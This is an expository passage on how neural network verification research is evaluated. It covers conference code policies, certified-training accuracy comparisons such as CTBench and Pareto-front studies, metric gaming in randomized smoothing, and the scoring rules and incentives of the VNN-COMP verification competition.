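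The number of papers also puts pressure on reviewers' time. ICLR now limits authors to 20 submissions each because growth has strained its review system. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues announced measures against "thinly sliced contributions", meaning many papers with small variations on one theme, in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*. The preprint server arXiv reported in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, and in October 2026 it capped submitters at two papers a month.

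Others can try to reproduce a paper's results after it is accepted. Hugging Face's *Instructions & Tutorial for Authors* invites people and their AI agents to reproduce ICML 2026 papers and publish a logbook of each attempt, which appears on a leaderboard. This could make checking take much less effort, especially where the code is public. But participants pick the papers, and they may not choose a certified-training experiment that needs a lot of compute. The results also come too late to affect whether a paper is accepted.

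### The NeurIPS track for evaluations and datasets

NeurIPS has stricter rules for code in its Evaluations & Datasets track than in its main track. NeurIPS changed the track's name from Datasets & Benchmarks in 2026 to reflect a wider scope, which includes evaluation itself as a subject of research. Accepted papers appear in the same proceedings as main-track papers, and NeurIPS aims for equally stringent reviews.

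If the main contribution is a reusable program, such as an evaluation toolkit, authors normally have to submit the code with the paper and make it public. NeurIPS tells reviewers to check that the code is accessible, executable and well documented, and to reject the paper if the code is missing without a convincing excuse. This check resembles CAV's smoke test, but the NeurIPS track does not explicitly require reviewers to compare the program's output with the paper's claims, as CAV's evaluators do.

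Code is optional for analytical or methodological work, but authors who withhold it must give a reason. Reviewers then decide whether they can assess the claims without it. The track also accepts replication studies and audits of earlier evaluations. A new benchmark does not need to include a method that beats a baseline.

This track gives neural network verification researchers a place to publish work that would look weak in a contest for certified accuracy, such as a platform for comparing verifiers or a study that repeats old experiments under equal conditions. A new verifier fits less well because the track is for tools that support evaluation. It would more naturally go to the main track, where code is optional.

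### How a certified-accuracy table works

A typical table has one row for each training method and a block for each dataset and distance $\varepsilon$. Common choices are 0.1 and 0.3 for the handwritten digits of MNIST, and 2/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so $\varepsilon = 2/255$ allows each value to change by up to 2 steps. To fill in a row, researchers train a network and run a verifier on the test images with a time limit per image. An image counts towards certified accuracy only if the verifier finishes its proof in time.

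Mao and colleagues compiled the published figures for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The years are those of the papers they credit:

| Method | Year | Main idea | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | 2020 | Tighten the limits on the final output | 71.52% | 53.97% |
| IBP | 2021 | Train with interval arithmetic | 66.84% | 52.85% |
| SABR | 2023 | Use intervals on a small part of the allowed region | 79.24% | 62.84% |
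| TAPS | 2023 | Use intervals for one part of the network and attacks for the other | 75.09% | 61.56% |
| STAPS | 2023 | Combine SABR and TAPS | 79.76% | 62.98% |
| MTL-IBP | 2024 | Mix an interval-based and an attack-based training goal | 80.11% | 63.24% |

The format makes progress easy to see. Certified accuracy rose by about ten percentage points in four years. Natural accuracy rose too, but remained below the 91.27% that ordinary training reached. At 8/255, published certified accuracy rose only from 34.97% for IBP to 35.44% for MTL-IBP, a difference of 47 images out of 10,000.

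Fixed settings also encourage researchers to tailor methods to them. SABR adds a step that shrinks the limits after each ReLU, and Mao and colleagues describe this step as a special case for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. For the same setting, MTL-IBP searches for attacks in a larger region. There may be good technical reasons for both adjustments, since training for a small $\varepsilon$ leaves more room to relax the limits. But the ranking of methods at 2/255 may not hold at other values, such as 4/255.

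The last four methods in the table train with objectives that are not sound bounds on the worst-case loss. Their certified accuracies can still be valid because a separate verifier checks the trained network. That verifier often comes from the same research group as the training method. De Palma and colleagues published both MTL-IBP and the verifier Oval, and the ETH Zürich group behind SABR, TAPS and STAPS also produced the verifier MN-BaB. A bug in one of these verifiers could make the certified accuracies in the table wrong, and the reviewers of the training paper may never have examined the verifier.

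### Copied numbers and an ageing leaderboard

Because verification takes a lot of computing time, authors often copy the figures for older methods from earlier papers. Mao and colleagues object that those papers used different verifiers and time limits. Suppose a verifier in an old paper proved 58 of 100 images robust with a limit of one minute per image, but would have proved 62 with ten minutes. A new training method that also reaches 62 with the ten-minute limit would appear four points better, although the new training may have contributed nothing. A later section examines how much of the reported progress remains when researchers rerun the methods under equal conditions.

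The conferences disagree on which recent papers a submission must be compared with. For 2026 submissions, NeurIPS treated work that appeared online after March 1, 2026 as contemporaneous, so reviewers should not reject a paper for performing worse than that work. Older preprints counted as prior work. At ICLR 2026, authors could be excused for leaving out any paper that had appeared only as a preprint. A results table that omits an older preprint could therefore be acceptable at ICLR but incomplete at NeurIPS.

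A central leaderboard could solve both problems if someone kept it current. Linyi Li and colleagues tried to provide one in *SoK: Certified Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2023), a survey that compared training and verification methods in a common framework. It listed the best certified accuracy as 51% for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 89% for MNIST at 0.3. Two years later, Mao and colleagues called the leaderboard outdated because newer methods had passed 62% and 93%. Anyone still relying on it could have mistaken a new method with 55% on CIFAR-10 for a record.

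Age may not be the only reason for the gap. The published figures for CROWN-IBP and IBP, which Mao and colleagues credit to papers from 2020 and 2021, are already above 51%. Li and colleagues may have used smaller networks or a less powerful verifier, or the higher figures may come from later re-evaluations. Whatever the reason, maintaining a leaderboard means adding new methods and sometimes rerunning old ones, and none of the three main tracks has a category for such updates. The NeurIPS evaluation track might accept a redesigned benchmark, but probably not a paper that only adds a few rows to an existing one.

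### Shared code and methods

Although the formal checks are weak, researchers in this community share a lot of code and build on each other's work quickly. Kaidi Xu and colleagues presented auto_LiRPA, a public library that automates bound propagation on GPUs for many kinds of network, at NeurIPS in 2020. The verifier α,β-CROWN builds on it. Such a library lets researchers try a new training idea without first writing the code that computes the bounds.

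Training techniques spread just as fast. In 2021, Zhouxing Shi and colleagues published a better way to initialise and stabilise interval-based training. According to Mao and colleagues, every later interval-based method in their comparison adopted it. Most recent papers also use the same network design, CNN7, which removes one source of unfairness when comparing their results.

Public code also lets outsiders find mistakes that reviewers missed. Mao and colleagues found that several implementations mishandled batch normalisation, a step that rescales values using statistics from a group of training images. When the programs split a group into smaller portions to save memory, they used each portion's statistics instead of the whole group's. Earlier papers had overlooked the problem, and Mao and colleagues argue that researchers could discover it only by reading the code closely, which most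 do not have time to do.

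## Do the reported gains in certified accuracy hold up when methods are compared fairly?

The gains mostly hold up at small $\varepsilon$ but mostly disappear at larger $\varepsilon$. Two research groups have rerun the main certified-training methods under the same conditions. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the best recent methods still certify over eight percentage points more test images than well-tuned interval training, the simplest method. At 8/255, and on MNIST at 0.3, the difference is small enough that a different random seed could produce it.

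### The competing methods

Training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct class a low score. For robustness, researchers would like to reduce the highest loss that any allowed input can cause. Computing that worst case exactly is as hard as verification itself, so each method uses a substitute:

- IBP (interval bound propagation) calculates the loss from interval limits. A training step takes about twice as long as in ordinary training.
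- CROWN-IBP tightens the limits on the final output, and a step takes about four times as long as in ordinary training.
- SABR searches for an input with a high loss (an attack), then runs interval arithmetic only on a small box around it.
- TAPS uses intervals for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest. Intervals overestimate the worst case and attacks underestimate it, so the errors partly cancel.
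- MTL-IBP mixes an attack-based loss and an interval-based loss with a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}.$$

The interval loss is never below the true worst-case loss, so IBP and CROWN-IBP train on a sound upper bound. MTL-IBP trains on a weighted average of the attack loss and the interval loss, which can fall below the true worst case. Suppose the attack finds a loss of 0.2, the true worst case is 0.5 and the interval loss is 3.0. With a weight of $\alpha = 0.01$ on the interval loss, the average is $0.99 \times 0.2 + 0.01 \times 3.0 = 0.228$, less than half the true worst case.

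SABR can miss the worst case too. The earlier toy network, $y = 2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-x_2)$, has a minimum of 0 when both inputs range over $[-1,1]$. If the attack stops at $(0.1, 0.1)$ and the box extends 0.1 in each direction, then $x_1+x_2$ lies in $[0, 0.4]$ and interval arithmetic gives $y \in [1.6, 2]$. These bounds are exact for the box, but the box does not contain the inputs where $y$ is 0.

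For networks trained with SABR, TAPS or MTL-IBP, the certificate comes from a sound verifier that checks the finished network. A low training loss does not prove robustness, and if the loss was misleading, the verifier proves fewer images robust.

### CTBench: common code and a common verifier

Mao and colleagues built CTBench to compare these methods under equal conditions. They implemented all of them in one library and used the same network design (CNN7), random seed and verifier (MN-BaB). They also tuned the training settings for each method. They included the strength of a penalty on large weights because networks trained with published settings often did much better on the training images than on new ones.

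Mao and colleagues corrected two problems with batch normalisation. One was the faulty handling of split groups. The other was that programs typically used running averages of the statistics for the attack, but the current group's statistics for the loss on unmodified images. The two losses therefore came from slightly different versions of the network, and researchers could not sensibly combine them. CTBench fixes the statistics once per group, which allowed Mao and colleagues to give unmodified images up to 30% of the weight in training. At small $\varepsilon$, this improved both natural and certified accuracy by a large margin.

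Nearly every method improved, but the older ones often improved most. The table compares the certified accuracy of IBP (figures published in 2021) and MTL-IBP (2024). Tiny ImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Dataset and $\varepsilon$ | Published: IBP / MTL-IBP | Gap (points) | CTBench: IBP / MTL-IBP | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.95% / 98.38% | 0.43 | 98.26% / 98.37% | 0.11 |
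| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.10% / 93.62% | 0.52 | 93.80% / 93.90% | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 52.85% / 63.24% | 10.39 | 55.99% / 64.41% | 8.42 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.97% / 35.44% | 0.47 | 35.28% / 35.41% | 0.13 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 17.87% / 26.09% | 8.22 | 19.82% / 27.73% | 7.91 |

A gap of 0.10 points on MNIST is 10 of the 10,000 test images. When Mao and colleagues repeated the training with three seeds, IBP and MTL-IBP tied at an average of 93.82%, with standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.21 points respectively. All six certified-training methods in CTBench succeeded on 9,180 of the images and none succeeded on 452, so their ranking at this setting depends only on the remaining 368.

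The published gap was hardly more reliable, since the earlier papers reported the best of three runs. If results are normally distributed, the best of three is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. For MTL-IBP on MNIST, that would be about 0.18 points, more than the gap that remains in CTBench.

At 2/255 the gap is 842 images, more than ten times the standard deviation of either method, so chance can't explain it. The outcome may depend so much on $\varepsilon$ because the best settings for MTL-IBP change with it. Mao and colleagues gave the interval loss a weight of only 0.01 at 2/255, but 0.5 at 8/255 and on MNIST at 0.3. The higher weight makes MTL-IBP much more like IBP.

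Certified accuracy alone also understates what MTL-IBP achieved in CTBench. At 8/255, its natural accuracy was 54.28%, against 48.51% for IBP, so a user who cares about ordinary images would prefer MTL-IBP even though the two certified accuracies are practically equal.

Mao was also the lead author of the TAPS paper, and Martin Vechev, another CTBench author, co-wrote the SABR and TAPS papers, so they were partly reassessing their own results. They had some interest in setting new records, but there is little sign that they favoured their own methods, since MTL-IBP, which came from another group, had the highest certified accuracy at 2/255.

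### Why a single configuration can mislead

Natural and certified accuracy often conflict, and every method has settings that trade one for the other. For example, the published result for CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 was 71.52% natural and 53.97% certified accuracy. CTBench raised certified accuracy to 57.11%, but natural accuracy fell to 67.60%. Calling this an improvement assumes that the 3.14 points gained in certified accuracy matter more than the 3.92 points lost in natural accuracy.

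Kaulen and colleagues avoid choosing between natural and certified accuracy by comparing Pareto fronts. A configuration is on the Pareto front if no other configuration is at least as good on both measures and better on one. For CROWN-IBP, they found a network with 76.33% natural and 60.94% certified accuracy, which beats both earlier results on both measures.

Kaulen and colleagues searched for the fronts with an optimisation program. It builds a statistical model of how a method's configuration affects the two accuracies, tries the configuration that should extend the front most, and updates the model with the result. They ran three searches of 100 training runs for each method in each setting, using fast incomplete verifiers to estimate certified accuracy. They then grouped near-identical configurations on the front and ran the complete verifier α,β-CROWN on one from each group, with a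 limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

They also list two configurations per method for comparison with earlier work. The table gives the configuration with the higher certified accuracy. Each cell shows natural accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Setting and method | Published | CTBench | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255: IBP | 66.84% / 52.85% | 67.49% / 55.99% | 69.18% / 55.99% |
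| CIFAR-10, 2/255: CROWN-IBP | 71.52% / 53.97% | 67.60% / 57.11% | 76.33% / 60.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255: SABR | 79.24% / 62.84% | 77.86% / 63.61% | 80.15% / 64.44% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255: MTL-IBP | 80.11% / 63.24% | 78.82% / 64.41% | 79.87% / 64.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255: IBP | 48.94% / 34.97% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255: MTL-IBP | 53.35% / 35.44% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 54.18% / 35.27% |
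| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255: IBP | 25.92% / 17.87% | 26.77% / 19.82% | 32.12% / 21.60% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255: SABR | 28.85% / 20.46% | 30.58% / 20.96% | 40.61% / 28.86% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255: MTL-IBP | 37.56% / 26.09% | 35.97% / 27.73% | 39.75% / 30.67% |

At a perturbation radius of 2/255, MTL-IBP still beats IBP by 8.55 points when the methods are compared fairly. Its advantage over CROWN-IBP shrinks from 9.27 points in the published figures to 3.60, which means that much of the apparent progress since 2020 came from running CROWN-IBP with poor settings. Only SABR and MTL-IBP networks are on the combined Pareto front of natural and certified accuracy. SABR is better where natural accuracy is high, and MTL-IBP is slightly better where certified accuracy is high.

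At 8/255, all four methods that Kaulen and colleagues compare in their main experiments contribute to the combined front. Another IBP configuration reaches 52.59% natural and 35.09% certified accuracy, 1.59 points of natural accuracy behind the MTL-IBP network in the table. In CTBench, IBP trailed MTL-IBP by 5.77 points. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger $\varepsilon$ has stalled and suggest that researchers focus on those larger values.

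A fairer comparison can also increase a reported gain. On Tiny ImageNet, MTL-IBP's lead over IBP grows from 8.22 points in the original papers to 9.07. But its published lead over SABR shrinks from 5.63 points to 1.81, and the SABR network has slightly higher natural accuracy.

### Was CTBench fair enough?

Kaulen and colleagues criticise CTBench for tuning each method to one trade-off between natural and certified accuracy, often at the expense of natural accuracy. In CTBench, Mao and colleagues write that their goal, as in earlier work, was to maximise certified accuracy, and they treat any improvement in natural accuracy as a bonus. They also plot how the trade-off changes for SABR, STAPS and MTL-IBP at 2/255, but their main comparison uses one configuration per method.

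A shared tuning procedure can also leave one method badly tuned. CTBench reports almost eight points lower certified accuracy for SABR on Tiny ImageNet than Kaulen and colleagues found. In CTBench, Mao and colleagues mostly kept the published size of SABR's small box and increased it only when many images could be neither verified nor successfully attacked. Kaulen and colleagues found that box size was among the most influential settings for SABR in every experiment. Box size may explain part of the difference, although they also varied the length of the training phases, the attack and several other settings.

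The effect of the batch-normalisation faults is less clear. In the one example Mao and colleagues give, IBP on MNIST at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the published settings reached 93.18% certified accuracy in the corrected code, up from 93.10%, and further tuning raised this to 93.80%. They warn against treating the two gains as separate effects of the corrections and the tuning, because the published figure was the best of three runs and the corrections made new settings possible. Kaulen and colleagues kept the older conventions for batch normalisation and still beat most of CTBench's results at small $\varepsilon$. Tuning therefore seems to have mattered more than the faults, at least in those experiments.

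Mao and colleagues accuse earlier researchers of systematically under-tuning their methods while trying to show an advantage over baselines. Neglect of rival methods would explain the weak figures for IBP and CROWN-IBP, but it does not explain why the SABR paper reported a result for its own method more than eight points below what that method could reach on Tiny ImageNet. Its developers may have stopped tuning once they beat the previous best result, or they may have lacked the computing time or automated search that Kaulen and colleagues used.

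The Pareto study has weaknesses of its own:

- The search trained each configuration only once, so a lucky run could put a mediocre configuration on the front. Kaulen and colleagues treat a difference from earlier results as significant only if it exceeds 0.5 points, the largest standard deviation they saw across three seeds. By that standard, the published 0.47-point advantage of MTL-IBP over IBP at 8/255 was never significant.
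- The fast estimates used in the search were sometimes poor guides. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the rank correlation between the estimated and final certified accuracies was only 0.33 across ten configurations (1 would mean identical rankings). The search may therefore have discarded some good networks.
- The main experiments tuned settings on the same test images that measured the final result. Kaulen and colleagues call this common practice "clearly problematic" and follow it only for comparability.

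Kaulen and colleagues tested the effect of tuning on test images by repeating the CIFAR-10 searches with a randomly chosen fifth of the training images as a separate validation set. At 2/255, the networks tuned on test images dominated the others for every method, and at 8/255 they almost always did. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overstated how well certified training works on new images. However, if the networks tuned on the validation set trained on only the remaining four fifths of the images, some of the drop in accuracy would come from having less data. Tuning on test images affects absolute accuracies more clearly than rankings, since authors tuned old and new methods on the same test images.

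Even a Pareto front of natural and certified accuracy leaves out training time. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) compares its method with CTBench's on a small CIFAR-10 network. One version has a certified accuracy of 51.60%, compared with 58.30% for CTBench, but its natural accuracy is about two points higher and it trains in 39 minutes instead of 184. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the user, but a ranking by certified accuracy alone would not show it.

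### How much depends on the verifier?

Mao and colleagues ran three verifiers on their CIFAR-10 networks at a perturbation radius of 2/255. In the table, IBP and CROWN-IBP are both training methods and fast, incomplete verification methods. The last column shows the share of images on which the attacks failed. No sound verifier could certify a larger share.

| Training method | Certified by IBP | Certified by CROWN-IBP | Certified by MN-BaB | Attacks failed |
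|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% | 56.10% |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92% | 54.86% | 57.11% | 57.28% |
| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% | 65.56% |
| TAPS | 28.22% | 50.14% | 61.27% | 62.62% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% | 67.69% |

The same MTL-IBP network has a certified accuracy of 0.62% or 23.31% with the two fast verifiers, where it ranks last, and 64.41% with MN-BaB, where it ranks first. The gains at small $\varepsilon$ therefore come from training and verification together. Someone who needs a proof within a fraction of a second might still be better off with a network trained by IBP.

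Future verifiers could also widen the gap between IBP and MTL-IBP. MN-BaB leaves 328 images undecided for the MTL-IBP network but only 11 for the IBP network, so a stronger verifier has much more room to raise the MTL-IBP network's certified accuracy. Today's leading verifiers rarely disagree. Mao and colleagues found that MN-BaB and Oval gave different results on only 15 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 and 9 at 8/255. But 9 images is still large relative to the gap between IBP and MTL-IBP at 8/255, which is only 13 images.

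The time limit also affects certified accuracy, more than it affects the ranking of methods. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image, certified accuracy fell, but mostly the same configurations stayed on the fronts. Total verification time at 2/255 dropped from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR. These are roughly sixfold and sevenfold reductions, although Kaulen and colleagues describe the saving as more than tenfold.

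They recommend short time limits when searching for good configurations and long ones for a paper's final results. They also want researchers to train networks that need little compute to verify, instead of certifying a few more images with ever longer time limits. One reason is that only groups with large computing clusters can currently run a fair evaluation. The search for MTL-IBP settings on Tiny ImageNet alone took 1,577 hours.

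Even 1,000 seconds is often not enough. Kaulen contributed a benchmark called Challenging Certified Training to VNN-COMP in 2026, drawn from six networks trained with MTL-IBP. Ladner and colleagues report the results of running α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network. Of the 60,000 tasks, 2,994 timed out. The two networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 were the hardest:

| Network | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out | Certified accuracy if every timeout were robust |
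|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 | 72.62% |
| Wider CNN7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 | 74.61% |

The standard network looks better by 5.76 points, but the wider one could be robust on more images, because 1,433 questions remain unanswered. A researcher who chose between the designs by certified accuracy would pick the one that is easier to verify with α,β-CROWN, which may not be the more robust one. Ease of proof can be a good reason to choose a network for deployment, since a guarantee that nobody can compute is of little use, but it is a misleading measure of robustness.

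The standard network also beats every CIFAR-10 result at 2/255 in the earlier tables, even though it uses a training method from 2024 and the usual CNN7 design. Researchers are evidently still finding better ways to apply MTL-IBP, so a published figure for a method is the result of one attempt to use it, and better results may be possible.

### When optimising a metric changes the methods

Randomized smoothing, a neighbouring branch of robustness research, offers stronger evidence that a popular metric can influence what researchers build. The technique classifies many copies of an input with random noise added and returns the most common answer. If a share $p_A \ge 0.5$ of noisy copies gets that answer, the answer provably stays the same for every input within distance

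$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A),$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Distance here is ordinary straight-line distance. The guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty, because a program has to estimate $p_A$ from a sample. Papers often summarise a method by its average certified radius, the mean of $R$ over the test images, with a wrong answer counting as 0.

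Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, showed that average certified radius rewards near-certainty on easy images. Raising $p_A$, the probability that a noisy copy of an image is classified correctly, from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much to the average as raising it from 0 to 0.76. On a test set with two equally common classes, a classifier that always gives the same answer is right on half the images. With the usual 100,000 noisy copies per image, it earns the maximum radius of about $3.8\sigma$ on each of those images, for an average of $1.9\sigma$ over the whole set. A classifier that is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every image averages only about $1.28\sigma$.

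Training methods shifted toward what the metric rewards. On CIFAR-10, leading methods had more images with $p_A$ near 0 than plain training with noise did, and also more with $p_A$ near 1. Sun and colleagues also measured how strongly easy and hard images influenced the network's weights. In plain training, an easy image had 0.45 times the influence of a hard one. In CAT-RS, the published method with the highest average radius, it had 4.28 times the influence. To test whether neglecting hard images was enough to raise the average radius, they discarded them partway through training and concentrated on the easy ones. This produced the best average radius on CIFAR-10 at all three noise levels they tried. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the average radius rose from 0.562 with plain training to 0.760, while accuracy at radius 0 fell from 68.7% to 59.3%.

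Most of the methods did not maximise the average radius directly. More likely, researchers tried various training goals and published those that scored well on it. Sun and colleagues surveyed 13 papers from leading conferences. Ten customised the model and claimed a state-of-the-art result, and seven of those based the claim on average radius without improving certified accuracy at every radius. The survey can't show what researchers would have done under a different metric, and some may have wanted large radii for their own sake. The methods did make progress at large radii. For example, at $\sigma = 0.5$ and a radius of 1.75, CAT-RS certifies 20.6% of images, compared with 4.8% for plain training. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius, so that readers can see gains at large radii alongside losses at small ones.

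## What does the annual verification competition reward?

VNN-COMP mainly rewards breadth, because a verifier has to handle almost every kind of network in the competition to win. It earns points for each question it answers correctly within a time limit and loses 15 times as many for an answer shown to be wrong. Speed has earned no extra points since 2023. Originality has never earned any, so a team can win with techniques it published years ago.

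The competition's organisers also run every verifier on suitable hardware, mostly on questions its developers have not seen, and compare its answers with those of the other verifiers. Artifact evaluators and conference reviewers can rarely do these things.

### How the competition runs

An instance in the competition consists of one network, one property and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances, such as the local robustness of one classifier around 200 photographs. The time limits in a benchmark should add up to at most six hours, although Ladner and colleagues list two 2026 benchmarks with totals of 11.5 and 15 hours. The regular track, which decides the main ranking, had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 instances in 2026. An extended track had six more benchmarks, which fewer participants had voted for.

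All teams use the same two file formats, ONNX to describe the network and VNN-LIB to describe what a counterexample would look like. The first version of VNN-LIB had no well-defined syntax, so each team wrote its own program to read the files, and the tools differed slightly in what they accepted, which can cause wrong answers. In *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023) attribute all 35 of NeuralSAT's penalties that year to constraints that it misread in a single benchmark. VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and ready-made parsers in several programming languages.

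Each team chooses one of three Amazon cloud machines of roughly equal cost. One has 64 virtual processors and no GPU, and the other two each have a GPU and fewer processors. In 2026, ten of the 13 tools ran on the same GPU machine. Teams also supply scripts that install their tool and obtain any licences it needs, such as one for Gurobi. With these arrangements, the organisers avoid the hardware and licence problems that artifact evaluators face.

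In 2021 the organisers ran the installation scripts by hand and often had to debug them with the teams. Since 2022 teams have only had to enter the address and exact version of their code on a website, which starts a cloud machine, installs the tool, runs it on the chosen benchmarks and shows the output live. Teams could test this way as often as they liked, but the cost grew with the number of tools and benchmarks. A tool that used the full time limit on every 2026 benchmark would run for 147.5 hours. The organisers have therefore published the evaluation platform so that teams can test on their own servers.

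Since 2022, the organisers have required benchmark proposers to include a script that draws new questions at random, to stop teams from preparing for particular ones. According to the reports for 2022 to 2025, participants fixed their tools' parameters before the final test sets became public. They still knew the networks and the type of question. Some benchmarks also have no new questions to draw. The one based on ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system that Reluplex was built for, had the same 186 questions in 2023 and 2026.

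### How the rules have changed

| Year | Correct answer | Incorrect answer | Speed bonus | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | No scores | No scores | None | Teams ran their tools on their own computers |
| 2021 | 10, or 1 if a simple attack found a counterexample | −100 | 2 for the fastest tool, 1 for the second | Organisers ran the tools, and a majority vote settled disagreements |
| 2022 | 10 | −100 | As in 2021 | A tool that reported a violation had to supply a counterexample |
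| 2023 | 10 | −150 | None | Speed bonus ended and penalty rose |
| 2024 | 10 | −150 | None | Regular and extended tracks |
| 2025 | 10 | −150 | None | Competition papers |
| 2026 | 10 | −150 | None | VNN-LIB 2.0 and stricter checks of counterexamples |

The first competition was friendly and had no winner. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023) explain in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* that nobody could compare the results because the teams' computers had 4 to 40 processors and 16 to 756 gigabytes of memory.

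Under the majority vote used in 2021, two verifiers that shared a bug could outvote a third that had the right answer, and the third would lose 100 points. That year, third place depended partly on which voting scheme the organisers used. The 2022 rule used counterexamples instead of votes to settle disagreements, since anyone can run a network on a proposed counterexample and check the output.

The speed bonus could raise the value of an answer from 10 points to 12. Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022), in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, describe how the organisers tried to make it fair. Loading software and acquiring a GPU can take about five seconds, so they estimated each tool's startup time on trivial networks and subtracted it. They also treated two times as equal if both were below one second or if they were within 0.2 seconds of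 each other. But Brix and colleagues acknowledge that the startup measurement was flawed and noisy, and that on easy questions startup could take longer than the verification itself. The organisers later dropped the bonus, probably in part because of these problems, though the 2023 report gives no reason.

Without a bonus, a verifier gains nothing by stopping early, so it should keep working on every unsolved question until its time runs out. Users with thousands of questions would often prefer a tool that gives up on those it is unlikely to solve. Brix and colleagues suggested one time limit for a whole benchmark, which would reward giving up early on such questions, but the competition still sets a limit for each question.

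### When does a doubtful answer pay?

Suppose a verifier is about to report a property as proved, and the answer is wrong with probability $q$. Let $d$ be the probability that someone exposes the error if there is one. The verifier then loses 150 points with probability $qd$ and gains 10 otherwise, so its expected score is

$$10(1 - qd) - 150\,qd = 10 - 160\,qd.$$

Reporting "unknown" scores 0, so answering has a higher expected score whenever $qd$ is below 1/16, or 6.25%. If the organisers exposed every error, a team would gain on average by answering whenever it was more than 93.75% sure. If they exposed a quarter of errors, that threshold would fall to 75%. If $d$ is below 1/16, a team gains on average by answering even when its answer is certainly wrong.

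Guessing was more worthwhile under the 2022 rules. With a penalty of 100 points, the expected score was $10 - 110\,qd$, which is positive when $qd$ is below 9.1%. For a tool that expected to be fastest, it was $12 - 112\,qd$, which is positive when $qd$ is below 10.7%. Ending the speed bonus and raising the penalty both made quick, careless answers less attractive.

A wrong counterexample is much more likely to be caught than a wrong proof. In 2026 the organisers checked every counterexample by running the network on it, so a bad one was almost certain to lose the team points. But they usually don't know the right answer in advance, and they normally accept a proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. So a team that cares only about its score has more reason to test its counterexamples than its proofs.

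SobolBox, a tool by Sarthak Das, shows that unsound proofs can earn points. It samples a network at many inputs, searches for the largest and smallest outputs, and reports the property as proved if the outputs it found rule out a violation. The search may have missed more extreme outputs, and Das describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound". In the 2026 regular track, the organisers counted 204 of its proofs as correct and penalised only two of its answers. Even if both penalties were for false proofs, only about 1% of its proofs would have been exposed as false, well below 6.25%. SobolBox got full marks on two benchmarks.

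$d$ may also have been close to zero on a benchmark of small vision transformers, a type of image classifier. Its proposers had mostly removed questions for which an attack could find a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 questions, while the next best tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 123. A program that printed "unsat" every time would have received the same full marks as ACT, although ACT's answers may all be true, and no other tool produced a valid counterexample to any of them.

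### How points become a score

For each benchmark, the organisers add up a tool's points $P$ and divide by $P_{\max}$, the points of the best tool. The written rules do not say what happens to negative totals, but the results published by Ladner and colleagues show that they become zero:

$$\text{benchmark score} = 100 \times \frac{\max(0, P)}{P_{\max}}.$$

The overall score is the sum over all benchmarks, so the 2026 maximum was 2,400.

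The lower limit of zero helps explain how NeuralSAT finished fourth with 94 incorrect results. All 94 were in two benchmarks. One was safeNLP, which concerns networks that classify sentences. The other was SoundnessBench, which tests whether verifiers make mistakes. The last two columns recalculate NeuralSAT's scores under different assumptions:

| | Correct | Incorrect | Points | Actual score | If the errors had been "unknown" | If scores could be negative |
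|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 963 | 86 | −3,270 | 0 | 89.2 | −30.3 |
| SoundnessBench | 27 | 8 | −930 | 0 | 50.9 | −175.5 |
| All 24 benchmarks | 2,637 | 94 | | 1,725.5 | 1,865.6 | 1,519.7 |

NeuralSAT lost 140 points and third place because of its errors, and PyRAT finished third with 1,813.6 points. If negative scores had been allowed, NeuralSAT would have lost another 206 points but stayed fourth, because the fifth-place tool had only 1,149.5. On safeNLP, the first 65 errors cancelled all the points NeuralSAT had scored, so the other 21 did not lower its score. On SoundnessBench, two errors were enough to do this, so the other six did not lower its score either.

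Because of this limit, a team that expects to end a benchmark below zero anyway can risk any number of further wrong answers without further penalty. The limit also lets developers enter a benchmark with an unfamiliar type of network without fearing that one bug will ruin their results on all the other benchmarks, which may encourage teams to support more kinds of network.

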